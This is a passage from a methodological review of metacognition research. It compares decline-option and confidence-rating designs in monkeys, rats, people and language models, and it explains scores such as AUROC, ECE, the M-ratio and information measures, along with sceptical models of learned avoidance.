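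*The interplay between uncertainty monitoring and working memory* (Coutinho, Redford and colleagues, 2015) reports a repeat of the experiment with students. Before each box, students in the load condition saw two digits and had to remember which was larger in value and which was printed larger. In an experiment with 20 practice trials, the load reduced declining on the hardest boxes from 16% to 3%. "Middle" responses to the same boxes rose from 15% to 28%. The researchers' model of the results showed almost no change in how accurately people saw the boxes.

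The decline response that the students gave up was useful. An error brought an eight-second buzz and lost a point, and Coutinho and colleagues calculated that a student who never declined would have lost more than twice as many potential points as one who never answered "middle". But declining may have seemed optional to people whose task was to classify boxes. The experiment can't show whether they couldn't monitor their uncertainty under load or decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

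When students had another 150 practice trials and regular summaries of the points they had won, lost and saved, the load had only a small effect on declining. The monkeys had far more practice (at least 983 trials for one and 1,517 for another), but the load still disrupted their declining.

A busy agent may therefore decline less without being more confident. This is a particular problem when an experimenter makes the main task harder by adding more to remember, which gives the agent more reason to decline but less capacity to decide whether it should. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the decline rate unchanged. Time pressure may have a similar effect, since Coutinho and colleagues cite an experiment in which strict deadlines reduced declining but not the main-task responses.

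These experiments don't show whether offering a decline option makes the main task harder. Comparing forced trials with trials from blocks that never offer the option, as described earlier, would test this.

### Checking for interference

The basic check is to have some agents do the main task without giving confidence ratings. Using a separate group avoids the carry-over that Bonder and Gopher found, but requires more participants. If the same agents must do both versions, half should start without ratings, and the experimenter should compare the first blocks separately, before any agent has switched.

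An experimenter would need about 1,600 trials with ratings and 1,600 without to show that a drop from 78% to 75% in a single animal is larger than twice its standard error. Double and Birney could detect a drop of this size with 108 trials of each kind per person because they averaged over 39 people. With two or three monkeys, a control block can rule out only a large disturbance.

Experimenters should also ask for the rating after the answer, and hide the rating scale until the agent can no longer change its answer. With a language model, they can ask about confidence in a separate pass. Asking for a judgement before the answer is riskier, at least for some people. Coutinho and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which older adults recalled less when they had to make a judgement before each attempt, but younger adults did not.

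When people answer before rating their confidence, the answer can influence the rating. Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, tested this with 23 people who judged which of two moving patterns had been on the screen longer. On half of the trials, they made the judgement silently and only rated their confidence in it. Leaving out the answer had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how well it tracked their accuracy. But the 95% interval for the difference in M-ratio ran from −1.42 to 0.89, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect on monitoring.

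The control group also needs a pause or task to fill the time the others spend rating. A pause of the same length, like Bonder and Gopher's, controls for the extra rest. The highlighted keys used by Li and colleagues also control for the extra response, and a question about coloured squares controls for the effort of making a judgement and using a scale. The pause is the easiest to use with animals, which would need training to respond to a highlighted key. Its length should match the time each animal takes to rate, because an animal that completes fewer trials per minute earns food more slowly, which could also change its performance.

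## How much each design reveals from the same number of trials

An imaginary agent faces 300 two-choice questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 100 of them, a 75% chance on another 100, and a 50% chance on the rest. It can tell the three kinds of question apart, but within each kind it can't tell which of its answers are right.

If the agent must answer every trial and gives no ratings, it gets about 73.3% right, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.6 points. As in the quiz, this score measures skill, not monitoring.

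In the decline design, the experimenter forces an answer on 100 randomly chosen questions and offers a decline option on the other 200. The payoffs put the best threshold for answering between 50% and 75%, so the agent declines whenever it would be guessing. It answers about 133 of the 200 questions and gets 85% of them right, compared with 73.3% on forced trials, a chosen-forced difference of 11.7 points.

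A share *p* based on *n* answers has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 3.1 percentage points for the questions the agent chose to answer and 4.4 points for the forced ones. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(3.1² + 4.4²), or 5.4 points.

In the rating design, the agent answers all 300 questions and marks each answer "confident" or "unconfident". It gets 85% of its 200 confident answers right and 50% of its 100 unconfident ones, a difference of 35 points with a standard error of 5.6.

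The 11.7-point difference is between accepted questions and all questions, while the 35-point difference is between accepted questions and doubtful ones. The experimenter can put both on the same scale by using the mixture formula to divide the chosen-forced difference by the share of questions declined, which is one third. This triples the difference to 35 points but also triples the standard error.

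| Design | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline option, as measured | 11.7 points | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Decline option, rescaled | 35 points | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Confidence ratings | 35 points | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so the decline design needs about eight times as many trials (16.2/5.6, squared) to match the ratings, or about 2,500 instead of 300. With 300 trials of the decline design, an experimenter who requires a difference of about two standard errors would fail to detect this agent's monitoring roughly four times in ten.

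### Where the factor of eight comes from

The two designs have similar standard errors before rescaling. The decline design does worse because two thirds of its forced trials are questions the agent would have answered anyway, so the measured difference is only a third as large.

If half of the trials were forced instead of a third, the decline design would need 7.4 times as many trials as the ratings, down slightly from 8.4. The share of questions the agent declines matters much more. If it declined only a tenth of them, with the same 85% and 50% accuracies, the decline design would need about 25 times as many.

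The calculation assumes that the agent's ratings contain no noise. If the agent pressed the wrong rating key on a tenth of trials, the 35-point difference would shrink to 27 points, which is still almost five standard errors. The ratings would do as badly as error-free declining only if the agent reversed nearly a third of them at random.

The calculation also assumes that asking for ratings doesn't change the answers. If it does, the rating design precisely measures behavior that the ratings have altered, and more trials won't correct that. Ratings also can't show whether the agent would decline questions it is unsure about, so an experimenter who wants to know that has to let it decline.

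Finally, the comparison uses only the agent's accuracy. An experimenter who knows which questions are hard can also check which ones the agent declines. This agent declines every 50% question and no others, and a few dozen trials would reveal that pattern. But an agent that had merely learned to avoid a certain type of question would produce the same pattern.

### AUROC and the value of a third level

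The difference of 35 points depends on where the agent divides confident from unconfident answers. The AUROC uses every level of the scale. To calculate it, the experimenter treats each confidence level in turn as the cutoff for "confident" and records the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers at or above it. The AUROC is the area under the curve formed by plotting the first share against the second.

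The agent gets 220 questions right and 80 wrong. On the two-level scale, it is confident about 170 of the right answers (77%) and 30 of the wrong ones (37.5%). With a single cutoff, the area is one half plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.70.

With a three-level scale, the agent can separate the 95% questions from the 75% ones. The three levels then contain 95, 75 and 50 right answers and 5, 25 and 50 wrong ones. The AUROC rises to 0.76 without extra trials, and its standard error is about 0.03 on either scale.

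A fourth confidence level would add no information, because the agent has only three degrees of confidence. Its AUROC can't reach 1, because half of its guesses are right by luck and it has no way of knowing which ones.

Although declined questions have no answers to score, the forced trials make it possible to estimate the two-level AUROC from averages. If *q* is the share declined, *C* the accuracy on chosen questions and *F* the accuracy on forced ones, then

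AUROC = ½ + (1 − *q*)(*C* − *F*) / (2*F*(1 − *F*))

This also gives 0.70 for the imaginary agent, but with a standard error of about 0.08 instead of 0.03. To estimate this score equally precisely, the decline design needs about six times as many trials as the confidence ratings.

The AUROC works for any task with right and wrong answers, and needs only ratings that put the answers in order. It ignores calibration.

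### Scores for calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The experimenter groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ |*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *f*ₖ is the confidence the agent stated for that group, and *o*ₖ is the share of the group that is right.

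The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), as in the quadratic reward described earlier, so lower scores are better. Fleming and Lau describe how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + reliability − resolution

reliability = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ (*o*ₖ − *a*)²

The overall accuracy is *a*. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so it is zero when calibration is perfect. Resolution is large when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels, so it reflects monitoring sensitivity.

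The table compares the imaginary agent with two others that give the same answers to the 300 questions. One is overconfident, and the other always states its average accuracy.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75%, 50% | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 0.76 | 0.167 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.200 |
| always 73.3% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.196 |

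The flat agent scores better than the overconfident one on both ECE and the Brier score, as the flat quiz player did under the quadratic reward. But the flat agent's resolution, one component of the Brier score, is zero, so its ratings carry no information about which answers are correct.

ECE also depends on how the experimenter groups the answers. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, but on only 70% of those it gives with 80% confidence. If there are equal numbers of both and the experimenter puts them in one group, the errors cancel out and the ECE is zero. Very narrow groups can inflate ECE because, with few answers in each, chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. The perfectly calibrated agent in the table would typically get an ECE of about 0.03 instead of zero with 100 answers at each confidence level, and about 0.10 with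 ten.

Both scores require confidence stated as probabilities, and both depend on main-task accuracy. An agent that always states 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it would score 0.27 on the full set of questions but 0.05 on the easiest hundred. The first part of the Brier score, *a*(1 − *a*), is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. An agent with no insight can therefore get a better Brier score on an easy test than an agent with insight gets on a hard one.

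### Accuracy at each level of coverage

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate an agent would be if it answered only a given share of the questions, choosing those it was most confident about. The imaginary agent gets 73.3% right when it answers everything, 85% when it answers two thirds of the questions and 95% when it answers one third. To answer exactly half, it would take the third it gets 95% right and a random half of the third it gets 75% right, for an accuracy of 88.3%. Ratings on forced trials provide the whole curve, as in Koriat and Goldsmith's method, while a decline option provides only one point for each payoff scheme.

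The curve is easy to interpret because it shows how many errors remain at each level of coverage. It doesn't measure calibration, since only the order of the ratings matters, and its height depends heavily on main-task accuracy. Comparing gains in accuracy instead of heights is fairer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) does this for four small language models by accepting the more confident half of each model's answers. But the maximum gain also depends on accuracy. An agent that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 60% can gain up to 40.

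### Correcting for main-task accuracy

The AUROC rises with main-task accuracy even when the agent's monitoring doesn't improve, because the agent guesses less on easier questions and so gets fewer answers right by luck. Psychologists developed meta-d′ and the M-ratio to correct for this in two-choice tasks.

The correction begins with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of main-task skill. In the sparse-dense task, for example, signal detection theory assumes that each box produces an internal signal, which varies at random from trial to trial. Dense boxes produce higher signals on average, and the subject answers "dense" when the signal is above some boundary. The two kinds of box give two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

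d′ = *z*(share of dense boxes called dense) − *z*(share of sparse boxes called dense)

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. Someone who says "dense" to 84% of the dense boxes and 16% of the sparse ones has *z* values of 1 and −1, so their d′ is 2. Someone more inclined to say "dense" might say it to 93% and 31%. Their *z* values would be about 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ would still be 2.

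In this theory, an ideal observer bases its confidence on the same signal as its answer and is more confident the further the signal is from the boundary. When d′ rises from 1 to 2, its accuracy rises from 69% to 84% and its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80. It uses all the available information in both cases, so its AUROC rises only because the task is easier.

Each value of d′ implies a particular curve for an ideal observer, so an experimenter can also work backwards from someone's confidence ratings to the d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced them. This value is called meta-d′, and the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the person's actual d′. For example, a person with a d′ of 2 whose ratings are only as informative as an ideal observer's at a d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5.

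The AUROC and the M-ratio can give opposite rankings of how well two agents monitor themselves. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) compared language models on different two-choice tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged whether sentences were positive or negative, and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences were spoken or written. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC than Mistral (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's task was easier for it, which raised its AUROC.

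### How well the correction works

The most thorough test of these scores, Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), compared 17 measures using six large datasets from people doing two-choice perceptual tasks.

He found that the AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest questions, and meta-d′ by 2.5. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, fell by only 0.18, so it overcorrects slightly. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ worked less well, and the result fell by 0.58.

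Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains why subtracting d′ from meta-d′ fails. A person who picks ratings at random has a meta-d′ of about zero, however good they are at the main task. Subtraction gives them −1 if their d′ is 1 and −3 if it is 3, so better task performance looks like worse monitoring. The M-ratio is zero in both cases. But Guggenmos found, in data from 6,912 people, that the M-ratio falls slightly as d′ rises, and concluded that no current measure is fully independent of main-task performance.

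Rahnev also tested whether the scores depend on how confident people are in general. He recoded the same ratings to make people seem more or less confident. The AUROC was about half a standard deviation higher with the more confident coding, and the effect on the M-ratio was about half as large. On a coarse scale, the AUROC depends on the cutoffs, as the quiz player's two-level scores showed earlier. Fleming and Lau had described it as unaffected by general confidence, which is true in theory.

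Favouring one of the two answers had no clear effect on any of the 17 measures, but the data for this came from only ten people.

Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default because no alternative clearly outperformed it. Calculating it involves dividing by d′, so it becomes unstable when people are close to guessing. He advises using tasks with a d′ above 1 (accuracy above about 69%). He also warns that an M-ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean information was lost between the decision and the rating, since other features of the experiment can lower it.

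### Mixing easy and hard questions

The M-ratio assumes that all questions are about equally difficult, and it can be misleading when they aren't. The imaginary agent has an AUROC of 0.76, while an ideal observer with the same 73.3% accuracy on equally difficult questions would have an AUROC of 0.70. The agent's M-ratio would therefore be above 1, nominally better than ideal, even though the agent knows only which kind of question it is facing. On 300 questions of a single kind, it would give every answer the same rating, and its AUROC would be 0.50.

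*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) found the same inflation in real data. In the original experiment, 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast, and the computer kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy at about 71%. Rahnev and Fleming scored each person on all 500 trials, then on only the trials with that person's most common contrast, about 122 on average.

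Accuracy was similar in both analyses, but including every contrast raised the AUROC by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.18. Matching the number of trials did not remove the inflation. Adjusting the difficulty to keep everyone at the same accuracy therefore inflates both measures, which is a particular problem if the difficulty varies more for some people than for others.

Whether the inflation matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. In everyday use, an agent faces both easy and hard questions, and recognising the hard ones is useful. But to test whether the agent notices its own errors on equally hard questions, the experimenter should use a single level of difficulty, or at least score each level separately.

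When difficulty has to vary, researchers can model how people form their confidence. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (Plate, Govil and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which confidence depends on the internal signal's distance from the boundary, divided by the person's estimate of how noisy the signal is. The score, called meta-uncertainty, is how uncertain that estimate is. Rahnev found that this score was only a little over half as precise as the other measures, so it needs more trials.

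### How many trials a rating experiment needs

To compare the precision of his 17 measures, Rahnev altered the ratings on a small share of trials, lowering confidence in right answers and raising confidence in wrong ones by one point. He then compared the resulting drop in each score with its normal variation. Every score dropped, as it should for a valid measure, and all the measures except meta-uncertainty were about equally precise.

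Damaging 2% of the trials lowered the scores by an average of 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials, 0.50 with 100, 0.70 with 200 and 1.04 with 400. Doubling the precision therefore takes four times as many trials, whichever score is used.

He also scored people's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials separately. On average, the two scores correlated at 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Scores from different days agreed much less. For the M-ratio, agreement was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, where 1 is perfect. Odd and even trials come from the same session, so a lapse in attention affects both, while conditions on separate days have much less in common. The different-day data came from a single experiment with 70 people.

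Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within the same people, and ideally at least 400 for comparing people with each other. Guggenmos also recommends at least 400 for the M-ratio, and an accuracy of about 80%. In his simulations with 400 to 600 trials, the correlation between two sessions was about 0.8 at 80% accuracy but only 0.4 at 60%.

With too few trials, the M-ratio can take implausible values. In experiments with fewer than 200 trials per person, Guggenmos found that 4% of people had a negative M-ratio and 10% had one above 1.5. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) reduces this problem by estimating the scores of a whole group together, which pulls extreme values towards the group average. It suits experiments with many people and few trials each, but helps little with a single animal or model.

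Very easy tasks need more trials too, because every score depends on comparing right answers with wrong ones. The imaginary agent makes 80 errors on 300 mixed questions, but would make only 15 on 300 of the easiest questions. If it were confident about 37.5% of its errors, the standard error of that share would be 5 percentage points with 80 errors and 12.5 with 15. Servajean and Servajean gave each language model 20,000 trials on a task where d′ was above 3 and only about 5% of answers were wrong.

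The way ratings are collected may also affect reliability. In the experiments Guggenmos analysed, the M-ratio was more reliable when people gave their answer and rating in one response (0.83) than when they gave them separately (0.51), though other differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap. Combined responses also lowered accuracy in the experiments with squares of dots, so the format that gives a more reliable score may also interfere more with the agent's performance.

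### Scores for open answers

Most of these methods are for two-choice tasks. For example, *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) provides software that calculates all 17 of Rahnev's measures, but only for experiments with two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers.

Meta-d′ has this limit because it needs a d′ to compare with. A question like "Who was the first emperor of Rome?" isn't one of two kinds of stimulus, and its answer isn't one of two set responses, so there is no table from which to calculate d′. A researcher could treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus. But Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ would then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the M-ratio would be close to 1 however good the monitoring was. Cacioli used the M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and later replaced it. Servajean and Servajean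 accept that relabelling is possible in practice but warn that it may break the assumptions behind meta-d′.

Cacioli's replacement builds on a measure proposed by Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It measures how much an agent's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether its answer is right. When a share *a* of answers is right, that uncertainty, measured in bits, is

*H*(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

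The uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 1 bit when right and wrong answers are equally common, and zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong. For the imaginary agent, with 73.3% right, it is 0.84 bits. Within the three levels of confidence it is 0.29, 0.81 and 1 bit, an average of 0.70. Knowing the agent's confidence therefore removes 0.14 bits of uncertainty, or 16% of the total. This percentage is Cacioli's score. With only two levels of confidence, it would be 12%.

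The score doesn't need a d′, bell curves or confidence expressed as probabilities. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, found that measures of this kind correlated strongly with the M-ratio in two face-matching experiments, so they seem to measure something similar where both apply.

Measures of information have two weaknesses. They don't depend on whether high confidence goes with right or wrong answers, so an agent that is always confident when wrong and unsure when right would get a perfect score. The AUROC is a simple check for this, since it would be zero for that agent. Measures of information also make confidence look more informative than it is when samples are small. With eight levels of confidence and 100 answers, random ratings would appear to carry about 0.05 bits. Cacioli corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the ratings among the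 answers and subtracting the average score of the shuffled data.

Dividing by the total uncertainty doesn't fully correct for accuracy, because it takes no account of lucky guesses. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) address this by calculating the least and most information that an agent with a given accuracy can provide. For a two-choice task at 73.3% accuracy, the answers and ratings together provide between 0.16 bits about which option is correct, if every answer is equally likely to be right, and 0.47 bits, if the agent is certain of some answers and guesses the rest at random. The imaginary agent provides 0.30 bits, a little under halfway between the two.

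Lucky guesses matter less for open questions, since few people would name the first emperor of Rome by chance. But accuracy could still affect the score if a more knowledgeable agent's errors are near misses, which are harder to notice. In Cacioli's data, the information score ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC. The AUROC is therefore a reasonable first choice for open questions, provided the experimenter reports accuracy alongside it.

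Open answers are also harder to mark, and an agent's monitoring score falls if it is confident in a right answer that the marker counts as wrong. Cacioli's original marking program often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the program, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third of four. An experimenter should therefore check by hand a sample of each agent's marked answers before comparing the agents' scores.

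## Ruling out explanations that need no self-monitoring

An agent doesn't need to consult any state of its own to decline the questions it tends to get wrong. It may learn to avoid a kind of question that has often led to errors and timeouts, much as an animal avoids a plant that once made it ill. This possibility is the main objection to treating a decline as a sign of doubt.

### Avoiding questions that pay badly

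The imaginary agent from the previous section faces equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. A right answer earns one pellet, an error earns nothing and declining earns 0.6 of a pellet. Suppose the agent has no sense of how sure it is and only keeps a running average of what it has earned by answering each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Average pay for answering | Pay for declining | What the agent learns to do |
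|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (95% right) | 0.95 | 0.60 | Answer |
| Medium (75% right) | 0.75 | 0.60 | Answer |
| Hard (50% right) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Decline |

The agent is correct on 85% of the questions it chooses to answer, but on only 73.3% of forced trials, which include the hard questions. Its chosen-forced difference is 11.7 points, the same as when it declined because it knew it was guessing.

Learned avoidance changes which questions this agent answers, but not how well it answers any one kind. It gets 75% of the medium questions right whether or not it has the option to decline. The standard that grew out of Inman and Shettleworth's pigeon study requires an agent to be more accurate on questions it chooses to answer than on those it is forced to answer, and requires this gap to widen as questions get harder. This agent would fail because it shows no gap on either kind of question it accepts.

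### A model that passes the usual tests

Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The comparative study of metacognition*, used formal models to show that a slightly more complicated agent can pass. Crystal and Foote describe how Smith and colleagues' model works in a task like sparse-dense. Each box produces a noisy impression of its density. The "sparse" response is strongest for impressions at the sparse end of the scale and weakens exponentially towards the other end, and "dense" does the reverse. The decline response has earned rewards in the past, which gives it a low strength that is the same for every impression. The agent makes whichever response is strongest.

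In a simplified version, the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and declining is the strongest response when the impression falls within one unit of the boundary between sparse and dense. The table shows the results for boxes at three distances from the boundary.

| Distance from boundary | Declined | Right on forced trials | Right when answering by choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
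| 2 units (easy) | 16% | 98% | over 99% | 2 points |
| 1 unit (medium) | 48% | 84% | 96% | 12 points |
| ½ unit (hard) | 62% | 69% | 82% | 13 points |

This agent declines harder boxes more often, and its accuracy gap widens with difficulty. The gap appears even among boxes of equal density because noise makes the same box look different each time. The agent declines when its impression of a box falls near the boundary, which is also when it would be most likely to answer wrongly.

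Smith, Beran and colleagues argued that rewarding the decline response directly is risky because it makes declining attractive in itself. They also argued that comparing chosen and forced trials doesn't rule out the possibility that an animal is avoiding stimuli on which it has made errors.

Whether the agent in the table lacks self-monitoring is debatable. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer's confidence depends on the same distance from the boundary. We could call the agent "unsure" whenever its impression falls within one unit of the boundary, without changing any number in the table. We therefore can't tell from decline rates and accuracy alone which description is right.

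### The sceptics' case

Crystal and Foote applied the 2008 model to most of the field's experiments, including their own with rats. They distinguish a primary representation, such as an impression of how long a noise lasted, from a secondary representation, which is about the primary one. Only a secondary representation would count as metacognition. They follow Morgan's canon, an old rule in animal psychology that favours the simplest sufficient explanation, and so put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an animal has a secondary representation.

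One account holds that Hampton's memory test doesn't rule out explanations that need no self-monitoring. In this model, the memory of an image fades during the delay, and the monkey declines once that memory is weaker than the constant pull of the decline response. When a trial shows no image, the most recent one comes from the previous trial and has faded even further, so the model also explains why monkeys declined most of these tests.

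Removing the reward for declining doesn't remove every incentive to decline. In a 2006 experiment by Michael Beran and colleagues, two monkeys judged whether a display of one to nine circles had more or fewer than a central number. A right answer earned a food pellet and an error brought a 20-second timeout. Declining brought neither and started the next trial. Crystal and Foote point out that the monkeys had earned food in earlier experiments for the downward joystick movement they used to decline, and that declining saved time.

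Suppose each of the imaginary agent's 300 trials takes five seconds, and each error adds 20 seconds. If the agent answers everything, it gets about 4.3 pellets a minute. Declining the hard questions raises this to 4.9, but declining the medium ones as well lowers it to 3.6. Crystal and Foote found a similar peak when they simulated Beran's experiment. An animal that changes how often it declines in order to get food faster could therefore settle on a useful rate of declining, even if declining never earns any food.

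Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, made a similar case with a more general model. Their simulated animal perceives stimuli with some noise, learns the average reward for each response to each impression, and chooses the response with the highest average reward.

The model at first predicted that Foote and Crystal's rats would never decline, because three guaranteed pellets are worth no more than a 50% chance of six. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore assumed that each extra pellet adds less value than the last. In their best fit, the value of a reward was the number of pellets raised to the power 0.46, which makes three pellets worth about 73% as much as six. With this change, the simulated rat declined the hardest noises.

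The model predicted that rats would be more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones at every noise length, but the rats showed this advantage only on the hardest tests. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that their model, which has no metacognition, shows this supposed sign of metacognition rather more clearly than the rats do.

The first version of the model also failed to match the results of Hampton's memory test, because the simulated monkey declined more often as the delay grew but then less often at long delays. The model matched the results only when Jozefowiez and colleagues also let it use the length of the delay as a cue. One of Hampton's two monkeys provides some support for this addition, since it declined more after longer delays without being any more accurate on the tests it chose to take. But adding a new cue whenever the model fails makes it harder to refute.

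Jozefowiez and colleagues admit that their model may not easily explain why monkeys that learned to bet on perceptual judgements then bet appropriately in a memory task. They don't accept this result as proof of metacognition, because another simple model might explain it. A working model of metacognition would persuade them if it explained the data better than models without metacognition.

Crystal and Foote would instead be willing to reinterpret the older results as metacognition if a new test produced results that only metacognition could explain. Foote designed her repeated-noise experiment as such a test, and her simulation of a model without metacognition supported her conclusion that the rats had shown metacognition. She and Crystal later decided that the full pattern of results didn't support that conclusion.

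### Replies from the dolphin's experimenters

Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, concede that Natua the dolphin may have learned to avoid tones near 2,100 Hz. They divide this objection into three parts: the animal can recognise the troublesome stimuli, it gets immediate feedback on its answers, and it may get a direct reward for declining. They argue that later experiments addressed each part.

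In a 1997 experiment, monkeys judged whether two boxes of pixels had the same density or different densities. The experimenters used several overall densities so that neither box by itself indicated the answer, which made particular stimuli less useful as cues. The monkeys mostly declined when the difference was just large enough to make the choice unclear. Their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people.

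A sceptic can reply that the difference between two boxes is a stimulus that an animal can learn to avoid. Smith and colleagues think this defines "stimulus" too broadly. They write that nobody would call it a reaction to a stimulus if an animal reported doubts about whether a proof of God's existence was circular. They admit that judging whether two boxes match is far less abstract, and that how convincing readers find the example depends on their prior sympathies.

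In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees that simple associative learning doesn't explain the results from primates. But he distinguishes the deliberate control of one's thinking from the ability to represent one's own mental states. On his view, a monkey could weigh up a difficult choice without thinking about its own uncertainty.

### Delayed and reordered feedback

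To learn which stimuli bring fewer rewards and more penalties, an agent has to connect each outcome with the stimulus that led to it. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*, made this much harder. Monkeys did the sparse-dense task in blocks of four trials and got no feedback until the end of each block, when they received all their food rewards, followed by all their 20-second timeouts. A monkey that had made two errors couldn't tell which two boxes it had got wrong.

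People and one of the two monkeys still declined mainly when they found the choice difficult. That monkey kept doing so when the experimenters moved it to new ranges of density, where it had received immediate feedback only on the easiest boxes.

This monkey declined two groups of boxes equally often, although when it answered, it was right on 95% of one group and only 24% of the other. An animal that avoided stimuli it usually got wrong should have declined the second group far more often. Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that how often the monkey declined didn't depend on its rewards.

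But the same result also suggests that the monkey was a poor judge of its own accuracy. With two possible answers, chance is 50%, so a score of 24% means it usually chose the wrong one. Crystal and Foote note that it was biased towards "dense" and switched between the two answers at about level 16 of 41 rather than in the middle. It seems to have declined when it was torn between the answers, unaware that it was switching at the wrong level.

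Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, argue that delayed feedback only makes the rewards harder to analyse. The monkey still got food and could still avoid timeouts by declining. They add that even an agent with perfect self-knowledge needs a reason to decline, as the payoff formula also implies.

In their view, the experimenter should ask what information the animal uses to choose its response, since rewards will influence that choice in any case. Delayed feedback helps answer this question because the animal then finds it very hard to learn how often each stimulus has been rewarded. But blocks with several difficult boxes will tend to end in more timeouts, so over many blocks an animal could in principle still learn to associate those boxes with timeouts.

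### New tasks and mixed tasks

Learning to avoid certain tones doesn't teach an agent to avoid certain boxes. If the agent declines the hardest boxes as soon as it can, it must be using something the two tasks have in common.

*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010) combined this test with delayed feedback. Monkeys and people did a series of very different tasks and received their rewards and penalties only after each block, in a rearranged summary. Both species still declined the hardest trials.

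Crystal and Foote argue that a constant pull towards declining would transfer too. Suppose a monkey already knows how to classify boxes as "sparse" or "dense" but has never had the option to decline. Its pull towards the answer it has learned is strong for easy boxes and weak for hard ones. When the decline option appears, the constant pull towards declining will be stronger only on the hard boxes, so the monkey will decline only those, even on the first day.

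If their argument is right, an agent with no training on the new task should have only weak responses to every item, so declining should be its strongest response on easy and hard items alike. An agent that monitors its own uncertainty and can already do the task would decline only the hard items. This test is difficult to run with animals, which usually have to learn a task before they find any of it easy, but it is practical with people.

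In another experiment from 2010, Smith's group mixed trials from four different discriminations in random order. The monkeys still declined the difficult trials adaptively, which they couldn't have done by adopting a habit suited to one task and keeping it for a whole session. But Crystal and Foote's model could still explain the result if the monkeys had already learned all four tasks, because the same pull toward declining would be strongest on the hard trials of each.

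### Declining and answering "middle"

The capuchins described earlier did one task with a decline option and another with a rewarded "middle" response. They readily used "middle" but hardly ever declined. If declining is just a learned reaction to boxes of intermediate density, animals should learn it about as easily as any other response to those boxes.

The "middle" response earned food, which could explain the difference. The experimenters therefore repeated the comparison after matching the two tasks' overall pace and rewards. Five of the six capuchins again used "middle" but not the decline option, and the sixth used both appropriately.

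The result counts against the idea that declining is just a third category for intermediate boxes. It is weaker evidence about what makes an animal decline, because most of these animals didn't. The later task with six shapes showed that capuchins decline more often when a guess is less likely to succeed, so their reluctance to decline here may partly reflect the odds of guessing correctly. The memory-load experiments described earlier give similar evidence from macaques that did use the decline option, because the load disrupted declining far more than "middle" responses.

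### Comparing answers to matched stimuli

Learned avoidance of difficult stimuli can't make an agent more accurate on stimuli of equal difficulty. If an agent gets 70% of a certain kind of trial right and declines 40% of those trials because of what they look like, it should still get 70% of the rest right.

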